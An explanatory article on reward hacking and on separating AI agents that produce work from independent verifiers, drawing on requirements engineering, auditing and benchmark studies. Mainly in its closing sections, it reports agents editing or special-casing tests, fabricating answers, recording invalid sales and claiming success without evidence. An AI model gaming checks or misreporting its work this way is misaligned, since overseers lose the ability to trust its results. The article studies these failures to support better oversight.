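# Independent verification of AI agents' work and protection against reward hacking

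## AI agents, the checks on their work, and reward hacking

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions. It reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and decides what to do next, and repeats this until it judges the task finished or reaches a limit. Companies use agents to write software, run analyses and formalise mathematics, often for hours with little human involvement. At the end the agent reports success and often supplies the evidence for it, such as passing tests.

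Independent verification means having someone or something separate from the agent judge its work. Much of the argument for it rests on reward hacking, which means scoring well on a check without accomplishing what its designers wanted to measure. Agents do this both in experiments and in ordinary use. The *producer* is the agent or team of agents that does the work. The *verifier* is whoever or whatever judges the work, which may be a test program, a proof checker, another AI model or a person.

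### What an agent does on a long task

Researchers usually measure the length of a task by how long it would take a person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelance contractor with little prior context could finish in two hours. METR pays skilled professionals to set these times. Agents now take on far bigger jobs. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof (one in which a computer program can check every step) of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's announcement of the model, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that formalising the theorem took 30 hours and also lists software migrations that the company's engineers could not otherwise have completed.

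An engineer at Anthropic described a smaller job in a March 2026 post on building whole applications without human help. The engineer asked, in one sentence, for a program for making retro video games. A planning agent expanded the sentence into a specification with 16 features, to be built over ten rounds. A building agent took the features one at a time, assessed its own work at the end of each round and handed it to a testing agent. Before each round, the builder and the tester agreed on the criteria for calling the work done, and one round, on the level editor, had 27. The engineer also gave the request to a single agent. Its application looked right when opened, but the game characters did not respond to any input.

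Long jobs also need a memory that outlasts one session. A talk at AI Engineer Europe 2026 described a common arrangement in which the first session writes a list of features, each with a flag showing whether it passes its tests, and every later session begins by reading the record of progress. A wrong entry in that record can mislead every session after it.

### Test suites as rewards and as release signals

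A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with what it should be. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) represents a test as a pair $(x, o)$, where $x$ is an input or a sequence of interactions and $o$ is the *oracle*, the rule for judging the output. For a program that sorts names, $x$ might be "Okafor, Bell, Lindqvist" and the oracle would require "Bell, Lindqvist, Okafor". A test suite is a collection of these pairs, and the pass rate is the share of them that the program passes. The suite only samples the program's behaviour, because there are far more possible lists of names than anyone could test.

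As *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) points out, agents now write more code than any developer can review, so human oversight narrows to checking whether the test suite passes. When it does, someone approves the code for use.

The same test suite can also serve as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a rule scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a coding task, the score can be the pass rate, which is then a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can measure directly. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) gives other examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and benchmark scores for competence.

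A test suite can act like a reward even outside training, because it can guide an agent's search for a program without changing the model. Many agents revise their code until every test they can see passes, and then stop. Sion and April observe that any passing program will end this loop, and that far more programs pass than are correct. If a developer uses the same suite for training, stopping and release, a flaw in it affects all three.

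### From what the user wants to a finished program

Whether a pass means anything depends on what the user wanted in the first place. The standard way to lay this out comes from requirements engineering, the study of how to state what a system is for. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the framework in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997), which by Zave's account grew out of ideas that Jackson had developed over many years. It has four parts:

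- $R$, the requirement: what the user wants to be true in the world.
- $S$, the specification: a written statement of what the program should do, in terms a programmer can implement directly.
- $W$, the assumptions about the environment. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary based on the 1997 paper, describes these as statements about how the world would be without the machine, or in spite of it.
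- $P$, the program.

The work succeeds when two conditions hold:

$$S \wedge W \models R \qquad\qquad P \models S$$

In words, the specification and the assumptions together imply the requirement, and the program satisfies the specification.

*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) illustrates this with a door lock. The requirement is that only authorised people enter a building. A lock cannot detect whether someone is authorised, so the specification tells it to open when someone types a valid password. This assumes that authorised people remember their passwords and keep them secret. That may well hold in an office. In a care home where residents share their passwords because they cannot remember them, the program can follow its specification perfectly and still let unauthorised people in.

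The same kind of failure killed two people in September 1993, when an airliner landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and a strong tailwind. It touched down so lightly that its left landing gear did not compress enough for the aircraft's computer to register a landing. The spoilers and reverse thrust came about nine seconds late, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, an extract from a software engineering textbook, recounts that the inquiry found the braking software had operated according to its specification. $P$ satisfied $S$, but $W$ included the false assumption that an aircraft on the ground presses down firmly on its wheels. The two formulas are therefore useful only to the extent that $W$ is true, which no amount of testing against $S$ can establish.

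An agent's test suite comes at the far end of this chain. It checks on a sample of cases whether $P$ satisfies $S$, and gives no direct evidence about whether $S$ captures $R$.

### Goodhart's law and the definition of reward hacking

The general problem is older than AI. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. People now usually quote a later version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* was about the auditing of British universities.

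*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways a measure can fail, of which two matter most here. The milder one is that the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal. If a coach picks basketball players by height alone, for example, some of them will turn out to be bad at basketball. The more serious one occurs when hard optimisation leaves the range in which the correlation held at all. Test suites look vulnerable to this second failure. Among programs that people write in good faith, passing the tests and working properly tend to go together, but an agent searching for anything that passes may go outside that group.

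Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Call a complete rule for how to behave a *policy*, written $\pi$, and let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average scores it earns on the proxy and on the true objective. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

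Put plainly, a proxy is hackable if some change of behaviour raises the proxy while lowering the true objective.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the robot may neglect the kitchen, but no choice that scores higher leaves the owner worse off, so this proxy is unhackable. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, yet the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. A proxy that rewards every room can also be hackable if its weights are wrong. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3 and the proxy counts each as 1, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) to cleaning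 the kitchen alone (worth 3).

Unhackable proxies are very rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or when one of the two is constant and so rates every policy the same. By that standard, practically every test suite is hackable. But the definition concerns what could happen, and Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

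A later definition, given by Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) in *Correlated Proxies*, is based on the outcome of optimisation. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true objective under some reference policy, such as the model's behaviour before training. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true objective lower than it was under the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict. The definition sensibly doesn't count an agent as hacking if it improves on the reference policy but falls short of the best possible behaviour.

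### Mistakes, lucky heuristics and cheating

A lot of bad work passes its tests without reward hacking. Suppose the specification for a library's software excludes "holidays" from loan periods. The agent takes this to mean public holidays, but the library meant the days it is closed, and no test covers the difference. This is an honest mistake, and the agent would have written the same code if there had been no tests.

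A heuristic that passes a test by chance is a little different from reward hacking. For example, an agent might habitually assume that every book has a single author, and the test data might contain only such books. The shortcut is wrong in general, but it was not selected because it passed. When a shortcut is selected for that reason, the case starts to look like reward hacking. Rogero applies the term to image models that learned to identify pneumonia by recognising scans from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates, and then did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The models had no concept of deceiving anyone, but training favoured the shortcut because it scored well, which is enough to count as reward hacking in Rogero's usage.

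The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines cheating in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) as taking an action that is outside the task's scope, or that the rules forbid, to reach a goal through a shortcut the task was not supposed to permit. AISI does not take the label to imply deceptive intent, and allows that a model which calls such an action acceptable may have genuinely misunderstood. Because the definition depends on actions and rules, a failed attempt counts as cheating even though it earns no score, which makes cheating wider than reward hacking in one way. It is narrower in another, because an agent that fits its code to the visible tests may be reward hacking without breaking any rule.

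An honest mistake, a lucky heuristic and a deliberate exploit can produce very similar code. Telling them apart usually requires the *trajectory*, the full record of the agent's reasoning and actions during the task, and even that may not be enough.

### The evaluation gap

Without knowing an agent's intentions, an evaluator can measure how far the passing tests overstate the quality of its work. The evaluator uses two test suites that cover the same requirements. The agent can see the *visible tests* while it works, but it never sees the *held-out tests*. The *evaluation gap* is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the held-out tests.

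Suppose an agent builds the library software, and 20 visible tests each try one operation: lending a book, returning it, reserving it, renewing it. The program passes all 20. Another 20 held-out tests combine the operations, for instance by having one reader renew a book that another has reserved, which the specification forbids. The program passes 12. The gap is

$$\frac{20}{20} - \frac{12}{20} = 1.00 - 0.60 = 0.40,$$

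or 40 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues calculate the gap this way for each program. Sion and April instead take a set of tasks and compare the probability of passing the whole visible suite with the probability of passing the whole held-out suite. Their formula counts the library program as a complete success on one suite and a complete failure on the other, so ten such programs would have a gap of 100 points. Figures from the two formulas are therefore not directly comparable.

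The comparison is only fair if the held-out tests add no new requirements. To ensure this, Zhao and colleagues supply a reference program for each task that passes both suites. An ordinary bug in how two features interact would also produce a positive gap, so they are too quick to treat any such gap as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. Small suites also give noisy results. If the 20 held-out tests were a random sample of possible tests, the 60% pass rate would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. A gap of zero can also mislead, because both suites may miss the same fault.

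The library program illustrates a borderline case. Suppose it failed the eight held-out tests because the agent had written each operation as a separate routine with its own copy of the records, so the renewal routine had no record of the reservation. The agent touched no test and broke no rule, and every routine does real work. This is not cheating by AISI's definition, but Zhao and colleagues count it as reward hacking, at the subtle end of a range that extends to programs that memorise the test inputs.

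Under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, the answer depends on how the agent reached its final code. If it started from nothing and each new routine raised both pass rates, no step raised the proxy while lowering the true objective. But suppose an earlier version kept one shared set of records and passed 18 visible and 17 held-out tests, and the agent then split the records to pass the last two visible tests. The visible score rose from 18 to 20 while the held-out score fell from 17 to 12, which is the kind of change their definition describes.

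## The argument for separating the producer from the verifier

The argument has four premises:

1. People who use an agent's work accept or reject it on the strength of evidence, because they cannot inspect all of it themselves.
2. Evidence that a producer gathers about its own work can look good when the work is bad.
3. Asking the producer to look again does not reliably bring the fault to light.
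4. A separate verifier catches some faults that the producer misses.

Developers already accept code in the way the first premise describes, so the dispute is mostly over the other three. Let $F$ mean that a piece of work contains a fault, and $M$ that the check misses it. The share of all work that passes the check with a fault in it is

$$\Pr(F) \times \Pr(M \mid F).$$

A better producer lowers $\Pr(F)$. A separate verifier lowers $\Pr(M \mid F)$, but only as far as its blind spots differ from the producer's.

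### Three ways a producer's own evidence fails

Sion and April distinguish three failures, which can occur alone or together. One is that the tests become the target, so an agent has no reason to do more once its checks pass. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes agents doing business tasks in software that companies use to manage stock and orders. The agents corrected mistakes such as wrong field names, which produced immediate errors, but poor business decisions usually produced none. The agents almost always reported success, whether their solution was good, mediocre or wrong. One agent invented a rule that damaged LED boards belong in the fridge and wrote working code based on it. Some of these mistakes may have come from ignorance of the business, but the checks gave the agents no reason to learn more.

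Code and tests can also share a misreading. In the library software example from the previous section, the agent misread "holidays" as public holidays. If the agent also writes the tests, they will all expect public holidays, and the program will pass them. In Sion and April's notation, the agent forms an interpretation $\hat{S}$ of the specification $S$ and derives both the program and the tests from $\hat{S}$. The tests then show only that the program satisfies $\hat{S}$, however many the agent writes. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent reads the specification for itself. If it starts from the first agent's code or explanations, it may pick up the same misreading.

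A producer that understands the task perfectly can still leave gaps in its tests. Sion and April give the example of a payment service. The customer's app attaches a label to each payment, so that if the connection drops and the app retries, the service recognises the label and does not charge twice. The specification tied each label to the user, and the agent's program did this correctly, but none of the agent's tests covered a user who retries in a new login session. When the researchers planted a fault that tied the label to the session instead, all the tests still passed. The tests would therefore not catch a later edit that introduced the same fault.

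These failures call for different remedies. Hiding some of the tests from the agent stops it from aiming at them, but does not help with a misreading if the hidden tests are based on the same interpretation, or with a gap that whoever wrote the hidden tests also overlooked.

### Models that check their own answers

Asking the producer to check its own work can make the results worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, with no outside help. On grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's score fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review, and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about common sense. Earlier researchers had reported gains from this procedure, but they had used the correct answers to decide when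 the model should stop revising, which kept it from changing right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. Debate among several copies of a model also did worse on the maths problems than a simple majority vote, scoring 83.0% with nine responses, compared with 88.2% for a vote over nine separate answers.

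Those models are now old, and the finding no longer holds in its original form. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models and found that reviewing their own answers helps on some tasks. It helped most on a logic puzzle in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a long formula comes out true. Solutions to this puzzle are hard to find but easy to check. Review raised Mistral Large's score from 34.6% to 65.0% and a Gemini Pro model's from 97% to 100%. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, a Gemini Pro model changed wrong answers to right ones on 10.6% of the questions and right answers to wrong ones on 9.3%.

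Some reported gains are also smaller than they look. According to *The Calibration Floor* (2026), a second attempt may simply state an answer that the first ran out of room to give. A large model called Hy3 gained 8 points on the grade-school maths problems after review, but its accuracy did not change on the questions where both attempts produced a readable answer. The paper treats this as exploratory evidence, partly because those questions may not be typical, and partly because two of its five runs on large models were incomplete or limited by usage quotas.

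Models do catch some errors as they work. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that models recovered from mistakes inserted into their reasoning. An inserted mistake is probably easier for a model to spot than its own, which looked right to it when it made it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li (2026) that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, because the errors that stronger models still make are deeper. If that is right, better models will make fewer mistakes but will not necessarily be better at finding the ones that remain.

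On long tasks, an agent's optimism can go unchecked for hours. One agent in *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research, wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its method was averaging about 17 points against 3,395 for the existing baseline. It made optimistic statements after changing the code or launching a new job, without any measurement to support them.

### Evaluators that prefer their own output

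A producer may also rate its work too highly in comparison with other work. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported a link between a model's ability to recognise its own news summaries and its tendency to prefer them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated that experiment and three others with an additional control. A judge that picks its own wrong answer over a right one might be biased, or it might simply find the question hard. So they also showed the judge a wrong answer to the same question from a different model. If $s_{\text{own}}$ is the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer and $s_{\text{other}}$ the probability that it votes for the other model's, the bias is

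$$\Delta s = s_{\text{own}} - s_{\text{other}}.$$

On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and half of the results lost statistical significance. Some bias remained, and on one set of questions Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers 22.9 points more support than it gave to other models' inferior answers.

Models can favor their own work even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve models to judge whether programs would pass specific tests, then checked the verdicts against the actual results. Most judges wrongly passed their own failing code more often than failing code from unrelated models. The ratio of these error rates was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5, although GPT-5 was also the most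 accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Difficulty may explain part of GPT-5's ratio, because the tests its code fails are likely to be ones it also finds hard to judge. But Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists after they control for difficulty and for the quality of the judge. On a separate test of instruction-following, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

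*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) found a different result when five older models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. The models favoured their own text by only 1.9 points more than expected, with an uncertainty range of −0.8 to 4.6. But they all favoured text by other models, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. Choosing between descriptions is very different from checking software, but the result is a reason to doubt that changing the model is enough to remove a bias.

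For someone choosing a verifier, how often it misses errors matters more than why it misses them. A model that approves its own broken code is a poor check on that code, whether it favours its own work or lacks an ability needed both to write the code and to judge it.

### An old rule in safety-critical engineering

The rule against self-approval is much older than AI agents. Textbooks on testing advise programmers against testing their own programs. In safety-critical industries, the use of separate checkers is called independent verification and validation. Sion and April draw on two standards. IEEE Std 1012 distinguishes three kinds of independence. Technical independence means that the verifiers have not helped to develop the product, managerial independence means that the developer does not direct them, and financial independence means that the developer does not control their budget.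 DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sorts software into levels by how much harm its failure could do, and requires more verification and more independence at higher levels.

Financial auditing works on the same principle and shows how hard it is to apply fully. A company prepares its own accounts and an outside firm examines them. In 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, the US Congress barred auditors of listed companies from keeping those clients' books, since they would be auditing their own work. But the company still pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the company happy.

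Businesses that use agents are starting to borrow these ideas. *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes Gregor Stewart, chief AI officer of the security company SentinelOne, who expects techniques from safety-critical industries to enter "average practice". So far, few people seem to use separate checkers. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) examined 50 published recipes for running coding agents with little supervision. Nine separated the agent that did the work from the one that checked it, and 39 used a single agent. Half relied mainly on checks with a fixed answer, such as whether a program runs without errors. Such a check is more objective than a model's opinion, but it does not prevent any of the three failures if the agent can see it or has written it.

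### Five principles for checking agents

Sion and April adapt the older standards into five principles:

- *No self-certification.* Nothing the producer makes, including its tests, counts as evidence on its own.
- *Information asymmetry.* The producer never sees the verifier's tests. It receives only examples of failures that it can reproduce.
- *Specification before code.* The verifier writes its first tests from the specification and fixes them before it looks at the program.
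- *Verify, do not repair.* The verifier demonstrates faults and leaves the producer to fix them.
- *Explicit residual uncertainty.* The final report lists, for each requirement, what nobody has verified, and a human decides whether to release the work.

Hiding the verifier's tests from the producer is meant to keep the producer from optimizing for them. Writing the tests before looking at the code helps the verifier avoid repeating the producer's misreading of the specification, because the code would suggest how to read it.

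They also redefine the three kinds of independence for agents. *Technical independence* means the verifier does not share the producer's conversation, explanations or files. It may also use a different model. *Managerial independence* means the producer's own process cannot start, configure or stop the verifier. *Incentive independence*, which replaces financial independence, means the verifier's objective does not depend on the producer's success. Each definition becomes less clear when applied to a difficult case.

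### Technical independence and the fresh copy

If the verifier is a new copy of the producer's model, started in an empty conversation, it has the same training and abilities as the producer, so the two may not count as separate.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rate their own code and other actions considerably more accurately in a new conversation than in the one where they produced them. For code, the chance that a model would rate a working patch (a proposed change to a program) above a broken one was 0.99 in a new conversation and around 0.9 in the original one. In another setting, models were five times more likely to approve an insecure patch in the conversation where they had written it. Neither simply telling a model that it had written the patch nor giving it more room to reason had much effect.

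A fresh copy of the same model can still badly misjudge the work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A fresh agent using the same model then examined each patch and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Patches that worked | Reviewer's average estimate | Chance of ranking a working patch above a failed one |
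|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

Random guessing would score 0.50 in the last column. The scores there are lower than the 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues measured, probably because the tasks were harder, requiring changes to four files on average. Starting afresh removes the effect of having just written the code, but it can't give a reviewer the skill to find a fault. Newer models may well do better than these three.

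Reading a plausible solution can make a reviewer worse at judging whether it works. In one task, an agent that had seen only the problem estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly named the main risk. A reviewer that saw the finished patch put the chance at 82%, and the patch failed. Across all three models, estimates made before any work began distinguished successes from failures slightly better, though Kaddour and colleagues caution that the differences were not statistically significant.

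The evidence so far supports giving the verifier a separate context more strongly than it supports using a different model. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than patches from other models, but Gemini rated GPT's patches above its own, and every combination of judge and author was overconfident. In Sion and April's experiment, a fresh copy of the producer caught more planted faults than the producer's own tests, and a model from another company brought no further improvement.

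### Managerial independence and the verifier on call

A verifier may have its own context and model, with the producer's process calling it whenever that process determines the work is ready. The process can also decide what to submit and how often.

Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts a certain faulty program one time in ten, at random. If the process can resubmit the program until it passes, the chance that it gets through within five attempts is

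$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41.$$

A loop that retries after every failure will do this automatically, even if nobody intends it. If the verifier always gives the same program the same verdict, resubmitting it gains nothing, but the producer's process could still skip the verifier or send it only the parts that work. A log of every submission, kept outside the producer's control, would at least reveal the retries.

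The application-building system from the previous section only partly separated the producer from the verifier. The building agent and the testing agent agreed on criteria before each round, which made it clear what the round had to achieve but also gave the producer a say in how the tester would judge its work. Sion and April would instead have a human approve a verification contract, a list of what the work must demonstrate, before the work begins.

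### Incentive independence and the verifier that wants a pass

Suppose a company trains a reviewing model and rewards it each time a change goes through without delay. The model gets the most reward by approving everything. Separate contexts and separate management don't fix this, because the producer and the verifier both gain when a change passes. A human reviewer whose bonus depends on shipping on time has a similar incentive.

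Rewarding the verifier for each fault it reports can make it report faults that aren't there. A safer reward would depend on both finding real faults and passing sound work. The company could, for example, mix work containing planted faults with work it knows to be sound and score the verifier on both.

Kaddour and colleagues changed the objective of some reviewers, telling them to look for bugs instead of asking them whether the patch was correct. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on patches that worked and by 12 on patches that failed, which left it no better at telling the two apart. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more on the failed patches, as a useful verifier should, but the differences were small enough to be chance. The reviewers were given instructions, not trained with rewards, so these results are weak evidence of how a trained reviewer would behave.

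### Cost, and producers that need less checking

Separate verification costs money, delays the work and produces false alarms. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary review cost \$0.23 per patch and a search for bugs cost \$0.52. Sion and April's verifiers used between 67,000 and 126,000 tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) for each program.

Whether this is worth paying depends on the harm that a fault would do. Suppose separation lowers the miss rate from $m_0$ to $m_1$, a released fault costs $L$, and the verification costs $C$. Leaving false alarms aside, the verification pays for itself when

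$$\Pr(F) \times (m_0 - m_1) \times L > C.$$

If 5% of changes are faulty and a verifier cuts the miss rate from 90% to 40%, a \$2 review of each change is worthwhile once a released fault costs more than \$80. A double payment could easily cost that much, but a typo in an internal tool may not. DO-178C applies the same reasoning when it requires more independence as the stakes rise. Macedo suggests measuring the cost of each change that survives verification instead. This is useful for budgeting, but a lenient verifier would lower the figure because the faulty changes it misses count as accepted.

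By the formula, the benefit falls as $\Pr(F)$ falls, so the objection that strong producers need less checking is partly right. Sion and April's producer, for example, wrote no faulty programs. But people tend to give stronger agents harder work, which raises $\Pr(F)$ again, and they need some outside check to know what $\Pr(F)$ is. The fresh reviewers in the table above thought that at least 61% of the patches worked, when the true figure was never higher than 35%. A strong producer's tests may also leave the same gaps that the payment service had, which will matter when someone changes the code.

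### Verifiers that repair what they find

Sending a fault back to the producer keeps the verifier independent, though it can seem wasteful when the verifier has already worked out the fix. If the verifier changes the program itself, part of the program is its own work, and no one independent has checked that part. The findings of Khullar and colleagues suggest that the verifier will then judge its own repair too generously, at least if it stays in the same conversation.

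Sion and April therefore have the verifier send the producer only the input that caused the failure, what the program did, and which guarantee this broke, without the test or a suggested fix. The producer can dispute the result on the grounds that the test contradicts the specification, which also helps expose the verifier's mistakes. In an emergency, it may make sense to let the verifier repair the program, but a new verifier should then check the repair.

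### Separately written programs that fail together

A more fundamental objection comes from research on N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification and a vote among the programs decides the output. The method's promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Engineers relied on a similar idea in the Airbus A310, where two different programs controlled the wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if they disagreed.

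In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing it with one another. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million test cases. Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, but in 1,255 cases two or more programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, there would have been only about 126 such cases, given how often each program failed. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

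Some of the shared mistakes were simple. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, for instance, more than one programmer checked the angle the points formed but forgot that both 0 and 180 degrees count. Later accounts, such as *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), partly blame ambiguous specifications. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults came from ambiguity, and suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. They had originally concluded only that the assumption of independence was false for this problem, so N-version programs might be less reliable than the theory predicted.

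Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents wrote in three programming languages, using models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The specification asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. An especially common mistake was to calculate instead the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger when the points form a long, flat triangle.

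Twenty-one of the 48 programs failed at least once, which gives 210 pairs of faulty programs. In 121 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, so comparing one with the other would probably have revealed nothing. Pairs from different agent systems did only slightly better than pairs from the same system (55% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65%).

Even so, voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the worst result from 10,469 to 419. A vote removes mistakes that only one program makes, but not those that two of the three share.

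Shared failures are therefore a reason to choose a verifier that works differently from the producer, rather than rely on a second attempt to differ by chance. For example, a verifier could check the circle calculation by confirming that moving one point further inside the triangle never requires a larger circle. It would not need to repeat the calculation that so many agents got wrong.

Shared blind spots also mean that multiplying the producer's and verifier's error rates can understate how much faulty work gets through. Suppose a producer's work is faulty one time in ten, and a verifier misses one fault in ten on average. Multiplying these rates gives 1% of the work passing with a fault. But if the verifier has similar blind spots to the producer, it might miss six in ten of this producer's faults, and 6% of the work would then pass with a fault. That is still better than the 10% that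 would pass with no verifier.

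## Experiments built to catch agents cheating

An agent that cheats its way past a test gets the same score as one that solves the problem, so researchers need other evidence to measure how often agents cheat. They can set a task that no honest program can pass, withhold some tests or data from the agent, or plant a loophole and record whether the agent uses it. They can also log everything the agent does and search the log for steps it should not have taken. Reported cheating rates range from 0% to more than 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how the experiments were designed.

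### Tasks with no honest way to pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. The "one-off" version altered the expected answer in a single test, which might, for example, require a function that recognises prime numbers to reject 7. The "conflicting" version added a test that contradicted an existing one. The instructions told the agent to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passed had put the tests ahead of the specification, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheated.

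The tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and SWE-bench, a collection of real faults from large open-source projects. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues discarded any altered test that the known correct solution could still pass. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Some agents edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote programs that recognised a particular test, or that gave different answers when the same question was repeated. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

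It's debatable how bad some of these passes are. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) points out that many of them involved correcting a wrong test, which a developer might welcome even though it broke an instruction. In another case, Claude Opus 4.1 followed a wrong test and said it was keeping the software compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was a pretext or a misunderstanding.

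Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, extended the same idea beyond programming contests. Two of their eight settings use contest problems with one wrong test. In a third, an agent has to complete several written tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty, and the agent cheats if it makes up an answer without mentioning that the file is empty. In a fourth, a sales agent cannot reach its quota with valid sales, and cheats if it records invalid ones.

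Two more settings compare behaviour under different conditions. A customer service agent has to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, and the researchers measured whether it left the link out more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. If $o_a$ and $o_f$ are the shares of angry and friendly customers who did not get the link, the cheating rate is

$$\max(0,\; o_a - o_f).$$

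An email assistant similarly had a chance to hide a message recommending a rival assistant. The comparison is clever because it looks for a pattern, and one omitted link wouldn't be enough to show a motive. But the formula turns every negative difference into zero, so random variation alone will push the average above zero, and small rates in these two settings are weak evidence of a motive.

The last two settings are multiple-choice questions in which a wrong answer or a harmful action would earn a high score. Every model cheated at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 had the highest average cheating rate, and the two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, had the lowest.

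### Hidden tests, hidden data and AI judges

Most real tasks do have an honest solution, and cheating on those is arguably more worrying. Gabor and colleagues' benchmark has 154 hard contest problems, nearly all solvable. The agent can see, run and edit most of the tests, but the researchers hold back 30%, up to a maximum of ten. To detect cheating, they check whether a program that passes the visible tests fails a held-out one, whether the agent edited or deleted the test files, and whether an AI judge that reads the problem and the final code considers the code a cheat. A person reviewed the flagged cases.

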